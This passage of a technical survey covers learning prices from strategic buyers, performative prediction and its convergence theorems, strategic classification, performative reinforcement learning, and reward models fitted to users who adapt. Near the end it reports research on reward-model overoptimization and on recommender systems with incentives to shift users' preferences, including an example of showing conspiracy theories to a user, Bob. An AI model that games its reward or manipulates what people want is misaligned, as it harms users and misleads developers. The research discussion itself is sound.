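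An earlier algorithm by Drutsa avoids this by returning to higher prices after a refusal. The 2017 algorithm never lowers its price. It starts at zero and raises the price as long as the buyer buys. When the buyer refuses, it repeats the price as a penalty, then charges it for a long run of rounds in which the buyer's answers don't affect later prices. The buyer has no reason to lie in those rounds, so the seller earns money even though it learns nothing. Both algorithms have regret of order log log T, the slowest growth possible even against an honest buyer. But patient buyers require long penalties. In Drutsa's analysis of the earlier algorithm, the penalty must be at least 5 repeats when the discount factor is 0.75, and 59 when it is 0.95.

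These fast rates apply to one buyer whose value never changes. *Dynamic Incentive-aware Learning* (Golrezaei, Javanmard and Mirrokni, 2020) studies auctions with several repeat bidders and a different item each time. A bidder's value depends on the item's recorded features, the bidder's own tastes, and a random part that the features don't explain. The seller sets a separate reserve price for each bidder.

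Their algorithm updates its estimates only at the start of each episode, and each episode is twice as long as the last. An impatient bidder therefore has to wait longer and longer to benefit from a lie. The algorithm also learns from who won each auction and ignores the exact bids. Suppose a bidder values an advertisement at $10, faces a reserve price of $6 and has no rivals. If they bid $7, they still win and pay $6, so the algorithm gets the same data as if they had bid $10. To mislead the seller, they would have to bid below $6 and lose the auction.

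Ignoring the bids also discards useful information. *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise* (Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang, 2019) keeps the bids and makes large lies risky. At random times, the seller lets only one bidder take part and sets that bidder's reserve price at random. A bidder who has bid far too low may then miss an advertisement they wanted, and one who has bid far too high may overpay. The seller also discards all data from before the previous phase, so old lies stop affecting prices.

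The rates below assume a fixed discount factor for the buyers. They leave out constants, and those that are powers of T also leave out slowly growing factors.

| Work | What the seller faces | Main protection against lies | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues | One buyer, fixed value | Small price cuts | √T |
| Mohri and Muñoz Medina | One buyer, fixed value | Repeating refused prices | log T × log log T |
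| Drutsa | One buyer, fixed value | Repeats, then rounds that don't affect later prices | log log T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues (2020) | Several bidders, known distribution of the random part | Delayed updates based on who won | (log T)² |
| Golrezaei and colleagues (2020) | The same, distribution unknown but of a known type | The same | √T |
| Golrezaei and colleagues (2020) | The same, distribution changing over time | The same, with more testing | T^(2/3) |
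| Golrezaei and colleagues (2019) | Several bidders, unknown fixed distribution of any shape | Random one-bidder auctions | √T |

Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. So if buyers discount the future, the seller's ignorance about demand affects the growth rate more than the buyers' lies do. The buyers' patience mainly affects the constant factors, which can be large.

### Buyers who misreport their characteristics

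A buyer who has never dealt with the seller can still mislead it if the price depends on personal data. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Home Depot, which researchers found was charging Android users more. A browser plug-in can make an Android phone look like another device. The plug-in doesn't change what the product is worth to the buyer, but finding it and learning to use it takes some effort.

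In Liu and colleagues' model, the cost of a false report rises with the square of its distance from the truth. Suppose a seller charges $2 more for each extra point on a score that buyers report, and lowering the report by s points costs a buyer s²/4 dollars. A buyer does best by lowering the report by 4 points, which saves $8 and costs $4. A seller that believes the reports then undercharges every buyer by $8, even if it has correctly estimated what a point is worth. They proved that any policy that ignores such lies has regret proportional to T.

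Liu and colleagues' own policy starts by charging random prices. These don't depend on the reports, so buyers have no reason to lie, and the seller learns how their true characteristics relate to what they will pay. The seller then bases prices on the reports, but corrects for the expected lies. The regret is of order √T, and Liu and colleagues proved that no policy can achieve a better rate.

In the example, the correction adds $8 to every price. This restores the seller's revenue, but buyers still spend $4 each on lying, because anyone who reported honestly would pay $8 too much.

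To make the correction, the seller has to know how much lying costs buyers. If it doesn't, it can compare what the same buyers report when prices are random and when prices depend on their reports. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an upper bound on regret for this method that is proportional to √(T/τ), where τ is the share of buyers who appear in both phases. If only 0.5% do, the bound is about 14 times as high as if everyone did.

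*SALE* (2026) distinguishes characteristics the seller can verify from those buyers only report, and personalizes the prices it uses for learning. In simulations of 204,600 rounds with 0.5% of buyers returning, its regret was 21% lower than that of a similar method without personalized experiments, and 53% lower than that of a standard learning algorithm.

These buyers lie to lower today's price and don't plan ahead, unlike the hotel's regular customer. They benefit immediately, so delayed updates and penalties in later rounds would not discourage them.

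### Buyers who profit without lying

Refund guarantees let customers benefit from a seller's experiments without misleading it. The regret rate that Feng and colleagues found for a guarantee lasting M periods applies to a seller choosing between two prices. With K prices, it becomes

√(KT) + min(M, K^(1/3)T^(2/3)).

With ten prices and a million periods, a guarantee therefore starts to matter at about 3,000 periods, and its cost stops growing at about 21,500.

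Customers who can watch prices for several periods and buy at the lowest one impose a similar cost. Feng and colleagues describe a 2016 result by Michal Feldman and others, in which the best achievable regret against such customers is of order T^(2/3) instead of √T. Feldman's model also lets demand change arbitrarily, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But in both cases the seller loses money, even with accurate data, because customers can take advantage of its lowest test prices.

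### Influence over one's own price

In the repeated models, whether a buyer gains by lying depends on how much the lie changes that buyer's own later prices. Amin and colleagues point out that if a different buyer arrives in each round and the seller learns only from earlier buyers, no buyer can gain by lying, because the lie can lower prices only for later buyers.

A seller can create the same separation among regular buyers. Golrezaei and colleagues (2020) describe a method by Yash Kanoria and Hamid Nazerzadeh that sets each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' bids. Bidders can't change their own reserve price by lying, so the method works even if they are as patient as the seller. The seller can earn nearly as much as from the best auction designed with full knowledge of demand. This is consistent with Amin and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a single buyer with no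 others to learn from. But the method requires bidders to be alike. If one company values hotel rooms far more than the others do, the seller can learn little from the others' bids about what that company would pay.

Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, limit each buyer's influence by chance instead. Buyers submit bids before seeing the price, and the seller secretly learns from only a random share ρ of the rounds. With values between 0 and 1, one lie can raise a buyer's later gains by at most

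2ργ/(1 − γ).

The seller also posts a random price in a share ε of rounds, so a bid that differs from the buyer's true value by e costs the buyer about εe²/2 on average. Suppose γ is 0.95, ε is 0.1, and a buyer who values the item at 0.8 bids 0.5. The lie costs the buyer about 0.0045. If the seller learns from one round in 1,000, the buyer could later gain up to 0.038, so lying may be profitable. If the seller learns from one round in 10,000, the gain is at most 0.0038, which is less than the lie costs.

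Huh and Kandasamy's guarantee is unusually broad. It holds for almost any sequence of true values and in every Nash equilibrium, where no buyer can gain by changing strategy alone. But their formula for ρ is so conservative that, with these numbers, the seller would learn from about one round in 39 million. Even over a very long time, the guarantee allows an average loss per round roughly proportional to ε. A practical version would have to learn from far more rounds and accept weaker protection.

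These guarantees also assume that each buyer acts alone. An app that books rooms for thousands of companies could have some of them refuse good prices to lower the price for the rest. Setting each company's price from the others' bids would not prevent this, because the app would control many of those bids too. The app would act as a single patient buyer with a large influence on its own later prices.

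## The theory of predictions that change what they predict

If a company refuses to pay more than $20 for a room worth $80, a hotel that learns to charge it $20 has a forecast that fits its records. An airline at the bottom of the spiral-down effect also has an accurate forecast. In both cases, the seller's own policy helped produce the data that seem to justify it.

Machine-learning researchers call predictions that change what they predict performative. For example, a navigation app that sends thousands of drivers down a quiet road makes the road busy, and a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest makes them more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which first appeared in 2020, sets out a general theory of such predictions.

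### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss, or error, on a data point z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data always come from the same distribution. Here they come from D(θ), where D is the distribution map, the function that gives, for each deployed model, the data that people will then produce. The model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

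PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. Neither property implies the other.

An invented example shows the difference. A seller faces demand of m − p at price p. Customers learn to wait when prices are high, so m is 100 − 0.5p′, where p′ is the deployed price, but the seller believes that m is fixed. Each season, the seller works out m by adding the price to the number of sales, then charges m/2, which would be the best price if m stayed the same.

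| Season | Price | Revenue the seller expects | Revenue it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 1,406 | 1,641 |
| 3 | 40.6 | 1,650 | 1,587 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 1,588 | 1,603 |
| Eventually | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The price of 40 is stable, and the seller's forecast at that price is exactly right. But actual revenue at any lasting price p is p(100 − 1.5p), which is highest at 33.3, where the seller would earn about 1,667. If the seller charged 33.3, it would estimate m at 83.3 and raise the price to 41.7, expecting to earn 1,736 but getting only 1,563. To stay at 33.3, the seller has to ignore the price calculated from its refitted model.

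Optimality is also harder to check than stability. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can test a model for stability using only the data from that model's deployment. To know that the model is optimal, the developer must also know what data every other model would have produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as a matter of hindsight and optimality as a counterfactual claim.

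### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each constant measures one link in the loop:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the model's numbers change by one unit, the data move by at most ε units on average.
- β measures how strongly a change in the data pulls on the model. It limits how fast the slope of the loss changes.
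- γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. A large γ holds the best fit more firmly in place.

If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, and the best fits to those data differ by at most εβ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the stable model.

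In the price example, the loss is minus the revenue, ε is 0.5, β is 1 and γ is 2. Each round cuts the distance from 40 to a quarter, from 10 to 2.5 to about 0.6. The threshold for ε is 2. (Perdomo and colleagues define β to cover changes in the model as well as in the data, which would make it 2 here and lower the threshold to 1. But their proof uses only the part that concerns the data.)

Retraining can fail if any of the conditions is not met. Suppose customers respond to price six times as strongly, so that m is 100 − 3p′. The stable price is then 20, but a seller that starts at 22 will next charge 17, then 24.5, 13.25 and 30.1, a price at which nobody buys. Perdomo and colleagues give another example, in which the loss has no curvature and retraining flips between two extreme models forever, however weakly the data respond to the model.

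They also proved that every stable model lies close to every optimal one if the response is weak. The distance between them is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. If prices in the example range from 0 to 50, L is 50 and the bound is 25. The true distance is 6.7, so the bound holds but says little, since it covers half of the possible prices. The cost of settling for stability rises quickly as customers respond more strongly.

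| Fall in m per unit of price | Stable price | Revenue | Optimal price | Revenue | Loss from stability | Retraining on the latest season |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 | 0% | Settles |
| 0.5 | 40 | 1,600 | 33.3 | 1,667 | 4% | Settles |
| 1 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 25 | 1,250 | 11% | Settles |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 12.5 | 625 | 36% | Diverges |

A developer can often stop the swings by retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. In the last row, a seller that averages its estimates of m over every past season moves from 22 to 17, 20.75 and 20.1, and soon settles at 20. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, proved a much more general result, which holds however people respond. The developer uses any learning algorithm with low regret, keeps every version of the model it produces, and deploys one of them at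 random each time. This mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would have done much better on the data the mixture produced. The shortfall is at most the algorithm's regret divided by the number of rounds, which shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

The mixture matters because a single stable model may not exist. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can cause a large change in the outcome. Even when one exists, finding a stable model can be computationally intractable if εβ/γ is above 1, according to a 2026 result that Farina and Perdomo cite.

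Their theorem also explains why low regret protected the hotel so little. Like stability, regret measures an algorithm's performance only on the data the algorithm received. Strategic regret is closer to optimality, because it includes the revenue an honest buyer would have brought in.

### The spiral-down effect as a stable point

In their 2006 analysis of the spiral-down effect, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt wrote G(L, x) for the distribution of recorded high-fare demand when an airline protects L seats. In later terminology, G is a distribution map. The theory applies even if customers don't act strategically, because the map describes only the data that follow from each policy.

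On Eijken's 60-seat flight with 50 flexible customers, an airline that protects L seats for the high fare sells the other 60 − L at the low fare. If L is at least 10, it then records L − 10 high-fare sales. If it retrained on its latest flight alone, it would protect ten fewer seats each time and reach zero on the seventh flight. Eijken's airline retrained on its whole history, so it didn't reach zero until flight 1,025.

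The convergence theorem does not guarantee convergence here. If two airlines start with protection levels five seats apart, each round of retraining leaves them five seats apart, at least until one level reaches zero. The distance between them is therefore multiplied by exactly 1 each round. The only stable level, zero, earns a quarter as much as the best one.

The theory matches this case only loosely in one important respect, because the airline wants revenue but its software fits a forecast of demand. If the loss measures forecast errors, protecting no seats is optimal as well as stable, since the airline forecasts no high-fare sales and makes none. Every other protection level produces an error, including the best one for revenue, 60 seats, where the forecast is ten customers too high. Aiming for optimality instead of stability would therefore not help an airline that judged its models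 by accuracy.

A model can lower its loss by making the world easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the predicted bias. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts heads 75% of the time, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The optimal model's probability is less accurate, but its average squared error is slightly lower because the coin has become more biased.

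### Applicants who change their data

Strategic classification, a term that Moritz Hardt and colleagues coined in 2016, is the problem of classifying people who alter their data to get a better result. For instance, someone applying for a loan may open extra credit cards to raise their credit score, without becoming any more likely to repay. An applicant whose true data are x reports the x′ that maximizes

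u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

where u is the benefit of reporting x′ to a classifier θ, and c is the cost of the change. The true outcome, such as whether the applicant will repay, stays the same.

These choices define a distribution map, so Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their theory. Suppose the classifier gives w points for each unit of some feature, and the effort of changing the feature by s units is as bad for an applicant as losing s²/(2ε) points. The applicant does best by changing it by εw units, so doubling the weight doubles the manipulation. ε is also the sensitivity of the data to the model. The buyers in an earlier example, who lowered their score by 4 points when each point added $2 to the price, follow the same formula with an ε of 2.

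The best classifier for a bank that expects this manipulation is performatively optimal. Game theorists call the outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. A bank that only retrains will also get close to this equilibrium if manipulation is hard enough to keep ε below γ/β.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that strategic classification usually models what people want, whereas performative prediction assumes only that their data respond smoothly to changes in the model. The smoothness assumption covers more kinds of behaviour but is less useful to a developer trying to predict how people will respond to an untried model.

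Pricing is harder than either in that the seller has less information to learn from. Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier learns from examples with known outcomes, whereas a seller sees only whether each buyer accepted one price. The seller in the price example could work out m from a single season only because it already knew how demand falls as the current price rises.

### Customers who remember

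In the basic theory, people respond to each model as if it were the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next data distribution from both the deployed model and the previous distribution. In one of their examples, some groups of people respond to the current model while others still respond to older ones. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) includes memory for a similar reason, since a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history that suits a new classifier.

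Memory makes the condition for convergence stricter. If the next distribution can move by at most ε for each unit of change in either the model or the previous distribution, Brown and colleagues' theorem requires

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

When β and γ are equal, ε must be below 0.5 instead of 1. An example shows why. Each outcome equals 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the current prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so each new outcome is 1 plus 2ε times the last one, and the outcomes grow without limit if ε is above 0.5.

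Memory can also stabilise retraining. In the price example with the strongest response, suppose customers respond to the price they expect, and this expectation moves only halfway towards the actual price each season. Retraining on the latest season then settles at 20 instead of diverging. High prices lower demand here, so old expectations partly offset the response to a new price, whereas in Brown and colleagues' example they reinforce it.

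Customers whose expectations adjust slowly create a different problem for a seller that tests prices. In the original example, m falls by 0.5 per unit of price. Suppose the seller has charged the optimal 33.3 for years, then raises the price to 41.7, the best price according to its refitted model. Customers' expectations move a tenth of the way towards the new price each season. Revenue rises from 1,667 to 1,719 in the first season and doesn't drop below its old level until the fifth, so a test that ended within four seasons would support the wrong price. Revenue then continues to fall towards 1,563.

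For this reason, Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, which is its loss once people have fully adapted to it. They compared retraining without waiting for people to adapt with retraining only after they had adapted, in a simulation based on 18,357 loan records. The simulation had three groups that learned about each new classifier at different times. Waiting for all three groups to catch up required fewer rounds of retraining when people's response was weak or moderate, but took longer overall. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest under both methods.

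How long a developer would have to wait depends on the setting. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation app's advice, but that loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new classifier. If a developer must learn from real deployments and people adapt slowly, finding a good model could take too long to be practical. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution to this problem.

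### Customers who look ahead

Strategic customers also respond to policies that the seller has not yet deployed. Whether they buy today depends partly on the fare they expect next week, so the seller's data cannot be modelled correctly as a function of current and past fares alone.

This behaviour fits the theory if we treat the seller's whole rule for present and future prices as the model. The distribution map then describes how customers respond to a rule they know and believe, so the optimum is the best policy for a seller who can commit to a rule. In the two-period price model, that policy is a constant price.

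In the equilibrium without commitment, the second price fits the definition of a stable model well, but the first doesn't. The second price is the seller's best response to the customers who remain, and they waited because they expected it. The seller chooses the first price knowing that a higher one would make more customers wait, whereas a seller that merely retrained would treat the number waiting as fixed. Retraining may also never reach this equilibrium, because customers who always expect last season's second price can keep the seller alternating between two mistakes.

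Still, commitment matters for a similar reason in both models. The seller in the two-period model is tempted to cut its price, and the seller charging the optimal 33.3 is tempted to raise it because its latest data make a higher price look better. Each loses revenue in the long run if it always sets the price that looks best given customers' past behaviour.

### Who adapts faster

The theory described so far assumes that the developer moves first and people respond. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed that the order depends on who adapts faster. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers in effect move first, and they do better by choosing emails that will lead to a favourable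 new filter.

Zrnic and colleagues cite a case from ride-sharing, where fares rise when drivers are scarce. Some drivers agreed to log off at the same time, waited for fares to rise, and logged back on. The company that refuses a good hotel rate to get a lower one next week uses the same tactic.

Both sides can gain when users lead. Suppose a platform predicts an outcome from one feature, and each genuine unit of the feature adds one unit to the outcome. Users want high predictions and can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the platform leads, users inflate it by the full 2 units, and by Zrnic and colleagues' formulas the platform does best by giving the feature a weight of only 0.2. The inflation then raises each prediction by 0.4. If users lead, they stop at 1 unit because they know that more inflation would make the platform give the feature less weight. The platform sets a weight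 of 0.5, and each prediction rises by 0.5. The platform also gains, because its loss from inflation falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

That result doesn't hold in the two-period price model, where the seller and the customers disagree about who should lead. The seller earns more if it leads by committing to its prices, but customers gain more if it sets the second price after they have decided whether to wait (0.163 on average, compared with 0.125).

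Users can lead only if they have enough influence over what the system learns. Zrnic and colleagues treat all users as one player with a shared strategy, an assumption that fits drivers who log off together better than holidaymakers who book separately.

A developer can also update frequently and still be the leader. The sellers in Amin and colleagues' models may change the price every round, following the buyer each time, but they lead in choosing the pricing algorithm because they announce it beforehand and keep to it.

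### Policies that make a series of decisions

Many systems make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to improve a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or state. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the theory to policies that change both the rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. A video site's recommendations, for example, may change which videos people enjoy and how often they return.

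A stable policy earns the most reward in the environment that its own deployment creates, but another policy may create a better environment. In Mandal and colleagues' simplest example, there is one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, the rewards are

a: 0.5 − εθ  and  b: 0.5 + εθ.

For example, a might be showing people unfamiliar videos, which makes their favourites (b) more enjoyable. Whenever the site uses a, b earns more than a, so retraining drops a. The benefit to b then disappears, and the site earns 0.5 per step. If it used a in a quarter of steps, it would earn 0.5 + ε/8 per step, which is 0.525 when ε is 0.2, but a would still look like a waste in the site's own data.

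Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the developer adds a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The strength of the penalty, λ, must satisfy

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ)/(1 − δ)⁴,

where S is the number of states, εᵣ and εₚ are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the movement between states, and δ is the discount factor. With ten states, sensitivities of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, λ must be about two million, even though the total reward can't exceed 10 if each step earns at most 1. A penalty that large would swamp the reward and make the policy spread its choices almost evenly. Retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

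*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) adds memory to this model. One of its examples is chatbot users who adapt gradually to a new policy. Like other early work on the subject, it looks for stable policies.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first method guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The method tries slightly different policies, compares the total reward from each after the environment has responded, and moves in the better direction. In the price example, a seller at the stable price of 40 could test 39 and 41, waiting for customers to adapt to each. It would earn about 1,619 at 39 and 1,579 at 41, so it would lower its price, although refitting demand at 40 would lead to no change.

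This search can fail when the reward has several peaks, because every small change from a minor peak lowers the reward. Chen and Huang rule this out by assuming that the environment responds smoothly, that the system visits every state often enough, and that a bonus for varied actions outweighs the environment's response. The guarantee therefore applies to the reward plus the bonus. *Performative Policy Gradient* adapts a standard method for improving a policy in small steps so that it accounts for the policy's effect on its environment.

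Both the stable and the optimal approach depend on how strongly people respond, which researchers have rarely measured. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, because collecting one would mean deploying many models and observing how people respond to each. Experiments instead use invented responses, sometimes added to real data such as loan records. A common pricing example assumes that average demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Such experiments can test whether an algorithm works for a given response, but not whether real people respond weakly enough for retraining to work well.

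## Reward models trained on people who adapt to the system

Developers of video feeds, music players and chatbots rarely know how strongly people respond to a new model, but they train the next one on those people's clicks, choices and ratings. People who change their behaviour can therefore change what the next version is optimised for.

### From people's choices to the next policy

In each round of the loop, the developer deploys a policy, records how people react, fits a reward model to those records and trains the next policy to score highly on it.

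For chatbots, the records are often comparisons between two replies to the same prompt. In the standard method, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, the reward model gives each reply a score R, and the developer assumes that people prefer reply a to reply b with probability

P(a beats b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

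Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that minimize the average of

−log σ(R(winner) − R(loser))

over all the comparisons. If 75% of people pick reply a, the best-fitting scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. If people split evenly, the scores are equal. When training the chatbot on these scores, the developer adds a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. If a new chatbot made every reply to some prompt less useful by the same amount, people's choices between replies would stay the same, and the reward model's scores would not reflect the decline.

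Most of the people who make these choices have used an earlier version of the system. According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), developers commonly assume that a person's reaction to a recommendation depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm that produced it. Airlines make the same assumption when they treat demand as independent of their pricing policy.

Training can also turn a small change in people's choices into a large change in the policy. Suppose reply b scores 0.01 more than reply a, meaning 50.25% of people prefer it. A chatbot that only maximizes its score will always give reply b, but will switch entirely to reply a if that share falls to 49.75%. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proved that such jumps can occur whenever several replies are almost equally good. A bonus for varied replies removes the jumps but makes the chatbot more random.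 The convergence theorem for repeated retraining requires the model to respond smoothly to the data, so it doesn't cover a policy that jumps.

### When only the replies change

Reward models can also fail when people don't adapt. The developer fits the reward model to replies from an early version of the chatbot. As training continues, the chatbot's replies become less like those, and the reward model scores them less accurately. The scores keep rising, but people find the replies no better, or worse. Researchers call this overoptimization.

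Ackermann and colleagues correct for it by giving more weight to old comparisons between replies that the new chatbot is likely to write. The weight for each comparison is

(P′(winner) × P′(loser) × P(winner beats loser)) / (P(winner) × P(loser) × P(winner beats loser)),

where P′ and P, applied to a single reply, are the probabilities that the new and old chatbots write it. The last term is the same above and below the line, because the method assumes that human judgement stays fixed, so it cancels. The developer can calculate everything else from the two chatbots. In tests on summaries and general chat, this correction produced better replies than standard training did.

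The cancellation fails if people's judgement has changed. Suppose the new chatbot is twice as likely as the old one to write reply a and three times as likely to write reply b, so every comparison between the two replies gets a weight of 6. If 75% of people used to pick reply a, but they split evenly after months with the new chatbot, then comparisons that reply a won should get a weight of 4, and those that reply b won should get 12. The developer can't work out those weights without asking people again.

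Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, instead update the reward model during training, using the chatbot's latest replies but no new human choices. The reward model sorts the replies to each prompt into those above and below its own estimate of the average, then trains on that sorting. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. This may help it score unfamiliar replies, but without new human choices it can't detect a change in what people want.

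Collecting new ratings solves the problem when only the replies have changed, because people apply the same judgement to the new material. If people's judgement has changed, or they have begun to express it differently, new ratings will reflect the change but won't show whether the developer should follow it.

### People who manage what they reveal

Suppose someone would enjoy a cat video, and watching it is worth 1 to them. They expect that if they click, the platform will show them too many cat videos, which will make their feed worse by 0.3 in each of the next five periods. If they discount each period by a factor of 0.9, the total loss is

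0.3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 1.11.

So they don't click, and the platform records a lack of interest in something they would have enjoyed. If they expected the effect to last only four periods, the loss would be 0.93, and they would click.

A viewer who avoids clicking because they expect the platform to infer too much from the click is making the same kind of calculation as a company that refuses a good hotel rate to get a lower one later. But the company wants the hotel to underestimate what it would pay, whereas the viewer and the platform may both want a feed that the viewer enjoys.

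Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour. Before a five-minute session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. A third group received no such information.

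Participants who thought ratings mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The uninformed group was roughly midway. Separately, the researchers promised half of all participants personal recommendations at the end. Those participants rated 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped three more songs within five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm more.

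The promise led people who often used music services to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for people who rarely used them. Frequent listeners presumably gain more from good recommendations, so this fits the idea that people plan ahead, although the estimates are imprecise.

Participants may also have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't explain everything, because people told about listening time rated fewer songs even though their instructions didn't mention ratings. But if people follow the algorithm's rules because they are planning for better recommendations, the rules should matter more to those who will receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, so habit or a wish to cooperate may explain part of the difference.

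The experiment measured how many songs people rated, not whether they rated them honestly. Evidence of false ratings comes from a survey afterwards. One participant wanted to hear more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others said they ignored songs they liked, used private browsing or kept several accounts. About 47% described trying to influence algorithms in daily life, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These shares are rough, because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers and reported a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47%.

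A platform can easily misread such behaviour. Suppose it tests a new recommender and users click "like" more often. They may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and be clicking more to correct them. A reward model fitted to likes would score both cases as success.

### When hiding a taste hurts others who share it

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, modelled what happens when many people manage what they reveal. In their example, a platform shows new users a random mix of mainstream videos, videos for a majority group and videos for a minority group. After a very short trial, it picks one type to recommend to each user. Both groups like most mainstream videos, but neither likes the other group's videos. A user gains 1 from watching a video they like, and the later recommendations count for twice as much as the trial.

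Suppose everyone likes 95% of mainstream videos, and minority users also like 95% of the videos meant for them. In equilibrium, minority users skip all mainstream videos, so the platform classifies anyone who watches a mainstream video and no minority one as a majority user. A minority user who watched everything they liked would have a 20% chance of being misclassified. Their expected loss would be 0.38, more than the 0.32 they lose by skipping mainstream videos.

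Each minority user would be at least as well off if the other minority users watched whatever they liked, because the platform would then no longer treat mainstream viewing as a sign that a user belongs to the majority. But no user can bring this about alone. The platform in this example could remove the problem by recommending mainstream videos to everyone. Minority users would enjoy these as much as their own videos, and majority users would lose only 5% compared with perfect personalization. A platform that relied on its viewing records would never find this solution, because the records would suggest that minority users dislike mainstream videos.

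Haupt and colleagues based the model partly on a survey of 100 American TikTok users, about 60% of whom said they did something to shape their feed. Some watched videos to the end because they belonged to the right category, even when they didn't enjoy them. About 28% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok offered a private mode that didn't affect later recommendations, though some of them were worried about embarrassment rather than their feed.

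*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) argues the opposite, that users mostly don't behave strategically and are too limited in their reasoning to do much of it. It predicts that any strategic behaviour will be fairly cooperative, such as supporting a favourite creator. The two surveys suggest that strategic behaviour is common, at least among people who take paid online surveys, but they don't measure how many clicks it changes. Even cooperative users can mislead a reward model. The Blink-182 listener gave the algorithm a false rating while trying to help it.

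### Systems that change what people want

The system may also change what people want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger and colleagues, 2020) describes how a learning system can change the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users. The paper calls an incentive to do this hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, however long it trained, and warns that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could lead the system to act on it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) adds that recommenders trained to do well over a long period gain by making users' preferences easier to satisfy.

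In a later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask whose judgement such a system should serve. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. At first he values each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he values each at 100. If doing nothing is worth zero, whether showing him conspiracy theories is better than doing nothing depends on which version of Bob judges it.

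| Number of showings | Bob judges each one at the time | Bob's original self judges all of them | Bob's final self judges all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 300 |

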